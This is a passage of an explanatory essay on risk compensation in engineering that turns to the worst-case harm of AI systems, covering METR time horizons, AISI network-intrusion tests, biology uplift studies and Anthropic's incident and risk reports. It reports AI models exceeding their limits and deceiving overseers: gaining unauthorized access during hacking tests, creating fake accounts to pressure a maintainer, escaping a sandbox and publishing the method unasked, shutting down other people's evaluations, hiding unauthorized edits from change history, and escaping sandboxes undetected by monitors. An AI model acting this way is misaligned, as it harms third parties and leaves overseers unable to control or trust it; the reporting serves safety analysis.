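The number of homes also grows in places without levees, so a before-and-after count exaggerates a levee's effect. If homes behind a levee increase by 80% while those in similar unprotected areas increase by 50%, only the extra 30 percentage points could be due to the levee. *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (Longenecker, 2019) made this kind of comparison for American cities and found that levees were associated with more residential property at risk. Levees also left homeowners more exposed financially, because official approval of a levee ended the requirement to buy flood insurance.

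National data also show the effect, and suggest that governments can reverse it. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used records of thousands of levees and about 70 years of land use. After levees were built, development accelerated more on the land they protected than in the surrounding counties. The effect later weakened and may have reversed, which the researchers attribute to regulation.

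A levee can also be worthwhile overall even if it harms some of the people behind it. In one district on the Mississippi River system, levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them, according to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*.

Flood maps may have a similar effect, even though they provide no physical protection. Researchers at NC State found that as much as 24% of development was just outside the zones marked high-risk on official maps. Some of those builders presumably wanted to be near water, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison over time.

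### Complexity and added protections

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems have both *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and *tight coupling*, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Three Mile Island was his main example. He thought that adding a backup or an alarm might not help, because it gives the system more parts that can interact.

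The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, had two rubber O-rings sealing each joint in its booster rockets. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. Instead, the first ring's failure led to the second's (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 fits Perrow's argument even more directly, because the protective software itself crashed the computers.

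Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied that some organizations run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found technical expertise, constant attention to small problems and a high priority on safety. Later work found that these *high-reliability organizations* are also willing to let the person who knows most make the decision, regardless of rank.

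Leveson and colleagues think both sides misclassified their examples. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no accident has caused a nuclear detonation. He put manufacturing among the least complex and tightly coupled, although refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents. Air traffic control, a favorite example of the other side, is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

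Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make his argument circular. A fair test would rate the design of individual plants or aircraft before looking at their accident records. Even if Perrow is right, his argument is mainly about how likely a severe accident is, not how much harm it could do. Adding an alarm to a chlorine tank doesn't increase the amount of chlorine in it, though an operator who trusts the alarm might store more.

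Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits, but disagree that making a system safer must make it more complex. They rank backups and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety, and prefer removing the hazard.

### Who bears the harm

Buyers have a strong reason to avoid products that might hurt them, and a weaker reason to pay to protect strangers from a rare disaster. Companies face similar incentives. Suppose a plant worth $500 million has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm to its neighbors. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so if the plant is its only asset, their expected loss is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that prevents the accident for $2 million a year would be worth the money to the neighbors but not to the owners.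 If everyday injuries cost the same company $3 million a year, though, it would save money by spending $2 million a year to prevent them.

Laws can widen this gap, as the United States has done by capping the nuclear industry's liability for an accident since 1957. Safety regulation and compulsory insurance help narrow it.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI policy, uses the distinction between users and outsiders to argue that unsafe technologies seldom make the world much worse. If flying were too dangerous, people would stop flying, which limits the harm from crashes that kill only those aboard. To do great harm through accidents, a technology would need to be very valuable to its users, put them at little risk, endanger many other people, and become safer only slowly. Garfinkel thinks this combination is unusual, because very unsafe products attract fewer developers, and because engineers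 can usually reduce the danger to outsiders over time. He worries more about technologies that harm others while working as intended.

He allows for exceptions, such as an early accident so severe that nobody could correct the technology afterward. Weapons of mass destruction are another, since a country that fears invasion may accept very high risks to have them. A critic replied that competition can also lead people to accept such risks with other technologies. In 1968 an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, although Denmark, which governed the island, had declared its territory nuclear-free. Denmark had good reason to want fewer such flights but could not stop them.

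Garfinkel's argument is about whether a technology does more harm than good, and it can hold even if the worst case grows. It also depends on users knowing the risk, but a company that has never had a disaster may underestimate the danger to both itself and its neighbors.

### Safety as a product of progress

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, sees safety as something that progress improves, along with speed and cost. Inventors created the railway air brake and the miner's safety lamp to prevent deaths. Electric light was brighter and more convenient than oil or gas, and it caused fewer fires. Wealth and science help against unforeseen dangers, as when a new antiviral drug works against an unknown disease.

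Most of this evidence concerns the routine accident rate. On the worst case, Crawford writes that more powerful technology can do more damage, that people tend to overlook rare disasters, and that learning from accidents will not be enough. He offers the 1975 Asilomar conference as a better model. Before it, genetic engineers paused some experiments for about eight months while they worked out safety rules.

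Progress has sometimes reduced both the accident rate and the worst-case harm. Early photographic film was made of cellulose nitrate, which catches fire easily and supplies some of its own oxygen as it burns. In 1929, burning X-ray film at the Cleveland Clinic filled the building with poisonous gas and killed more than 120 people. Manufacturers replaced nitrate with acetate, which burns about as readily as paper, and had largely finished by the early 1950s. Film fires became less likely, and a room full of burning film could no longer fill a hospital with poisonous gas. American chemical plants have also improved on both measures since 2000, and the clearest example is the waterworks that stopped using chlorine gas.

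In both cases, people removed the dangerous material itself instead of adding a guard or an alarm.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Aviation fits the common-cause explanation best. Jet engines were more powerful and more reliable than piston engines, so they allowed larger aircraft and also prevented accidents. Incentives probably explain why the risk fell so far, since crashes mainly harm the passengers and crew. After 1980, greater reliability favored smaller twin-engine jets over the largest aircraft, which counts against any general rule that safety makes the worst case worse.

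Chemical plants used large tanks because of economies of scale, and incentives led to so many of the tanks being near crowded neighborhoods. Trust also contributed at Texas City, where low injury rates discouraged executives from intervening.

Nuclear power fits the explanation of growth in scale and skill, though liability limits may have contributed. Trust has affected the number of reactors in operation more than their size. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its entire fleet for a time, which reduced exposure but not reactor size. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety reforms led to costlier accidents, but this is hard to test. They found that accident rates differ up to threefold between regions, so one could check whether regions with lower rates had more extreme losses, but there are probably too few accidents to tell.

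In power grids and computing, design choices such as linking two regions or sharing a cloud service often prevent small failures but let a large one reach more people. In simulated grids, suppressing small failures also used up the safety margin that contained large ones. In computing, trust may be further increasing the harm a large failure can do, as firms that rarely see an outage move more of their work to one supplier and stop maintaining alternatives. They may also be doing this because it is cheaper.

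The two motives would produce different behavior after a failure. After the Microsoft 365 outage, researchers could compare Microsoft's customers with similar firms that used another email provider. If trust matters, Microsoft's customers should be more likely than the other firms to pay for a backup system, even though prices have not changed. If cost is the main reason, the two groups should behave similarly.

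Chemical plants may offer the best test, because companies in EPA's program report both their recent accidents and their worst-case release. Researchers could follow plants that make similar products and see whether those that go several years without an accident later store more of a dangerous chemical than the others. They would need to account for growth in production, which could increase a plant's stock regardless of its safety record.

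## The largest harm AI systems could cause

A chemical company can calculate its worst-case release from the contents of its largest tank. An AI model has no comparable quantity, because it is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it. The most harm it could do depends on its abilities, the permissions people give it, the number of copies running, and the systems that rely on it.

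### Abilities, permissions, copies and dependents

Suppose a company uses an *AI agent*, an AI system that acts through software, accounts or machines, to handle its invoices. If the agent only drafts payments and an employee checks each one, its mistakes will usually cost very little. If the same agent, with no change in its capability, can pay out up to $10,000 a day without approval, the company can lose that much each day. If 500 companies each run a copy with that limit, and the same kind of fake invoice fools every copy on the same day, they could lose $5 million together in a common-mode failure, like the CrowdStrike crash.

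A model can also do harm by going offline. If those 500 companies have no other way to pay their suppliers, an outage halts payments at all of them, even though no copy made a mistake.

Abilities matter most when they let a system escape its other limits. The $10,000 limit holds only if neither the agent nor a criminal who controls it can bypass the limit. Unlike chlorine in a tank, which can't increase its own quantity, an AI agent may be able to expand its own permissions. An agent that is good at hacking might find the password to a larger account or start more copies of itself.

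An AI system can cause harm even without permission to take actions, because a person who wants to build a weapon may need only its advice. The worst case then depends on what that person could do with the advice.

### Tasks of up to 27 hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

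P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people needed, h is the *50% time horizon* (the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

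A 50% horizon can mean different things to a company and to an attacker. If b is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Those figures matter to a company that needs a dependable assistant. The same curve gives the agent a one-in-ten chance on a task of 243 hours, which might be enough for an attacker who can run 100 copies and needs one success. Repeated attempts probably help less than this suggests. GPT-5, an older model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and failed every time on another third. The curve is also unreliable for tasks much longer than any METR has tested.

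The growth rate of the time horizon is better established than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

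Models do worse on messier work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and that none met its standard for employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations, which other people made, more than METR's measurements.

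These results are good reasons to doubt that AI could soon run a company or a research program alone. They are less reassuring about hacking, because models do best on tasks with checkable answers, and an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked. A horizon also doesn't directly measure harm, since deleting a hospital's records might take a few seconds and a month of work on a video game is harmless.

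### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no way in left on purpose. The network took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

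Three OpenAI models attempted it, and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. It said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework.

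The test is strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly secure network without human help, but real attacks would be harder. OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which should make the public version refuse such work, were off during the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All 12 runs attacked the same network. Even on that network, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, and the runs are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

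The damage from breaking into a network depends on what the network controls, what backups exist and how soon someone notices, so a break-in alone is not enough to estimate the harm.

The price of an attempt may matter more for the worst case than the success rate. At $168 per attempt, $1 million would pay for about 6,000. A skilled team of human hackers can already break into well-defended companies, but it can't attack thousands of them in the same week. AI providers would probably notice thousands of attempts run on their own servers, but they couldn't see attempts by someone running a stolen or openly published model on private machines.

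### Biology: advice and laboratory work

Tests of AI's biological abilities have found large effects on written tasks and smaller ones in the laboratory. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they answered only questions in their own specialties. In an Anthropic trial that year, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a serious risk.

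An attacker would need more than a plan. In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted a series of virology tasks in a laboratory. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range of 0.7 to 2.6 times includes both no effect and a doubling. The models in all three studies are also more than a year old.

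AI that helps a beginner mainly makes a biological attack more likely. The possible death toll depends on the pathogen, which reproduces on its own, and experts in a government program could already attempt such an attack without AI. AI would raise the worst-case harm from a biological attack if it helped someone create a pathogen more dangerous than experts could make unaided, but none of these tests measures whether it can.

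### Attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. However, the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

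The phrase "marked rise" doesn't give the size of the increase, which could partly reflect better detection. The NCSC says these tools are easy to notice, which would make AI attacks more visible than careful human ones. It also warns that future tools may be harder to notice.

So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks more common without making the worst one larger. The NCSC takes a similar view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that the hacking incidents of the preceding months were at root failures of security, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts blame from companies to their products. Even if they are right about blame,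 weak security matters more when many more people are able to test it.

A week after its reassuring statement about good practice, the NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. The NCSC's own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that progress in AI changes the risks for every organization. The earlier reassurance and these warnings are compatible because they concern different models. In the autumn, attackers relied heavily on cheap open models, and good practice could stop those attacks. Zero Energy followed many of the same practices, but the two Astra models still got in. If open models reach the Astra models' level, good practice alone may prevent a smaller share of attacks, though a security team that watches the network might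 stop many of the rest.

In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could do far more harm than the ones it has described, since a power grid or water system serves millions of people. The warning is a forecast, meant partly to persuade organizations to spend more on security.

### No equivalent of seats or tank contents

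Anyone can count an airliner's seats before takeoff, but developers have to test an AI model to find out what it can do, because nobody can tell by inspecting its file. The results depend on the tools, instructions and computing time they provide. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different setup.

Test scores also lack a natural unit. An airliner with 600 seats holds twice as many people as one with 300, but a model that scores 80% isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40%. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in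 all of them, but this doesn't show how much more damage the newer model could do.

Time horizons were meant to solve this problem by measuring AI ability in hours, but a tenfold increase may be a larger gain at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

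The closest equivalent in current law to measuring a tank's contents may be measuring the computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Companies can estimate this number before training begins. But better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, and the number doesn't measure what a system is permitted to do, how many copies are running, or what depends on it.

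For a single use of AI, one can often calculate a limit on the harm, such as the $10,000 a day that the invoice agent could pay. Adding up these limits across all the uses of a model is much harder, because developers don't know every permission their customers grant and nobody counts the copies of an open model. EPA's worst case for chemical plants also rests on somewhat arbitrary assumptions, such as a 10-minute release in a light wind, but every plant uses the same ones. AI developers have no such standard scenario, so their worst-case estimates can differ even when they agree about what a model can do.

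### Could AI cause human extinction?

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

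1. AI systems become better than people at research, planning and persuasion.
2. Developers can't reliably control what goals these systems have, so some end up with goals that nobody intended.
3. Such a system tries to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal.
4. It gains access and copies faster than people can respond, and then pursues its goals at humanity's expense.

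Each step could fail. The evidence for the first step is that AI systems are becoming more capable, and especially that they contribute to AI research. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. After seeing this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would surpass the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50% chance before 2029. These forecasts moved a lot in response to one uncertain estimate, so they could easily move back.

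Zero Energy is relevant to the fourth step because it shows that models can gain access nobody gave them. But the models in that test were following instructions to break in, so the result is not evidence that a model would do so for its own purposes. It therefore does not settle the second or third step.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's ability from its power to change the world around it. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy because organizations had to change how they worked, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a company would test a system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail long before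 anyone gave it much power. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's finding that models still fall short on open-ended tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model. A model that writes a marketing email can't determine whether someone will use it for fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They also expect AI to help defenders, because a software company can use it to search its own code for flaws before attackers see the code. The NCSC's remarks about good practice support this view.

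Their argument is strongest for power that people deliberately give to AI. A hospital that takes ten years to trust AI with its systems limits what its own AI can do by mistake, but not what an attacker's AI could do after breaking in. So one of the main disputes is whether defenders can keep up with attackers. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, the danger may be greatest in the next few years, and organizations that are slow to adopt AI would also be slow to defend themselves with it.

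The two sides disagree more about how likely the worst case is than about how large it would be. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year would mean 820,000 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-billion chance would mean about eight. Someone who accepts the first probability should treat AI as one of the world's largest dangers. Someone who accepts the second could reasonably set extinction aside and worry about fraud and blackouts instead.

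Experience so far can't settle which figure is closer to the truth. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two weeks before AISI published its results. Years without a catastrophe from weaker models are poor evidence about Astra, just as decades of flights by older 737s were poor evidence about the 737 MAX.

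## AI failures in ordinary use and the risk that remains

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but ordinary AI failures are common enough to measure. Some of the best data come from driverless cars, because miles driven are a clear measure of exposure and airbag deployments are easy to identify.

### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

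| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in all injury crashes would be about 74%.

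Researchers outside the company found similar results. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Other companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

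Replacing human drivers with Waymo cars clearly prevents crashes, but it is unclear whether the cars are still getting safer. When the fleet had covered about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% compared with human drivers for the three types of crash, almost the same as now. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gave older figures for Phoenix and San Francisco of 0.82 injury crashes and 0.23 airbag crashes per million miles. The current rates in those cities are 0.56 and 0.67 for injury crashes and about 0.3 in both for airbag crashes. Injury crashes therefore seem to have become rarer and airbag crashes more common, though different routes or counting rules could explain either change.

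Even 271 million miles is a short record for judging how often the worst accidents happen. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars also share software, so many can fail in the same way at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets.

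### Errors on easy questions

One way to measure ordinary failure in chatbots is to ask them questions that almost anyone could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), from a team at Google, contains 544 such questions, developed from ones that some AI model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

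A small error rate can produce a gap of that size. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries would get all five right about 86% of the time. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and can't fix its mistakes, would finish a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because its questions were developed from known mistakes. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses only text would see fewer errors. The results also cover only one date, so they can't show a trend. Scores on many older tests have risen quickly, so errors on any fixed set of questions have probably fallen. But people give better models harder work, and the share of their requests that go wrong may have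 fallen much less.

### Rising counts and unknown exposure

Reports of AI incidents are increasing. In July 2026, there were more than 300 reports of loss of control, a loose term for AI systems acting outside the limits people set.

A count like this can't show whether agents are becoming less reliable, because nobody publishes the total number of tasks that agents do. Suppose reports rise from 100 a month to 300. If agents' work grew from 10 million tasks a month to 100 million over the same period, the rate fell by 70%, from 10 reports per million tasks to 3. If the work only doubled, to 20 million tasks, the rate rose by 50%, to 15 reports per million.

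Reports can also rise because reporting improves, as with incidents on Norway's railways. Some databases include items that aren't accidents, such as OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which is about a company's own risk report. Other incidents go unnoticed. AISI built a monitor to catch agents cheating in its tests and described the results as lower bounds because the monitor might miss some cases.

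Even the failure rate per task is a poor measure, because tasks are getting longer. If failures per hour of work fall by half while the average task becomes ten times as long, failures per task rise about fivefold. Which rate matters depends on whether a user cares about the amount of work done or the number of tasks that went wrong.

Some measure of exposure is available for two cases from the summer of 2026. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have gone online, or about one incident per 47,000 transcripts. The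 scan left out another set of transcripts, where the company later found a fourth incident.

In the second case, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, internet access during a hacking test. The model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) called the incident serious, though it caused no real-world harm. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that OpenAI's agents also took unauthorized actions in AISI's testing.

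The two rates differ by a factor of about 10,000, and neither is a good estimate for ordinary use. In both cases the testers had told the models to hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Companies can calculate failure rates more accurately for their own agents because they can see both the failures and the total amount of work. In April 2026 Anthropic published such figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability, and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work.

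Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also says that the model probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

Testers who tried to get Mythos Preview to help with something harmful succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and the new model was no more likely to refuse harmless requests. Deceptive behavior also fell by more than half. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Mythos Preview cheated less often than any earlier Claude model. But in one test, which began partway through a conversation where the model had already started to sabotage a safeguard, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

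Anthropic also recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations that other people were running.

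The model tried to get around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses during internal use. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it, for example by keeping an unauthorized edit out of a file's change history. Anthropic concluded that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal of its own. Anthropic saw no incidents of comparable severity with the final version.

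Anthropic's earlier testing had missed the worst of this behavior. For the first time, the company had spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely as an agent. It later said that its automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well, and that finding rare behavior takes many transcripts. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000.

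### Better guides and harder climbs

Anthropic explains how its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest by comparing it to an experienced mountain guide. The guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and because the guide's skill lets clients reach the most dangerous parts of the mountain. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, its work is often harder for people to follow, and people have more reason to let it work unsupervised.

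In a companion report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company separately assesses whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Including the size of the harm gives a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × average harm

The table applies it to two invented models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 2 million |
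| Harmful attempts per million tasks | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful attempts per year | 100 | 40 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 25% |
| Average harm from a success | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

The newer model makes 80% fewer harmful attempts per task than the older one, but its expected harm is twenty times higher. Successful attempts double from 5 to 10 a year, while their rate stays at 5 per million tasks. To keep expected harm at the older model's $50,000, the newer model could make only one harmful attempt per million tasks, 99% fewer than the older model makes.

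Anthropic has not published estimates of all three factors, so its statement about the greatest risk is a judgment. AISI has measured something close to the chance of success. In its tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, refused to take part in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports.

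If the refusal rate was the same for the weakest sandbox, about 16% of those runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was following instructions and its safeguards were off, so this doesn't show how often it would attempt an escape on its own. The monitor also caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. Still, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

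The Mythos Preview case is also unusually direct evidence that safer routine use can lead people to take greater risks. With levees and chemical tanks, researchers have to infer that people took more risk because they felt safe. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that it saw the model reach unprecedented reliability and "accordingly" used it more broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. Greater ability would probably have led to wider use anyway, but Anthropic would presumably have supervised a less reliable model of equal ability more closely.

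The analogy to a mountain guide is imperfect because a company can give an agent difficult work while restricting which accounts and machines it can reach, whereas a guide can't make a harder mountain less dangerous. Anthropic's limited release was one such restriction. A more skilled agent therefore doesn't have to be riskier, though each restriction also makes it less useful.

### From "very low" to "low"

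Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misaligned actions by its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The rating excludes deliberate misuse by people and what the company calls "honest mistakes" by the model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, and Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 in almost the same words a few months later.

| Date | Models | Rating |
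|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

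On this scale, "low" is worse than "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, explains that the August change reflected greater uncertainty after the disclosures about hacking tests. In the August report, Anthropic said its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

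The disclosures were evidence about how well Anthropic could detect misbehavior. One of the four incidents happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. The Next Web, however, describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

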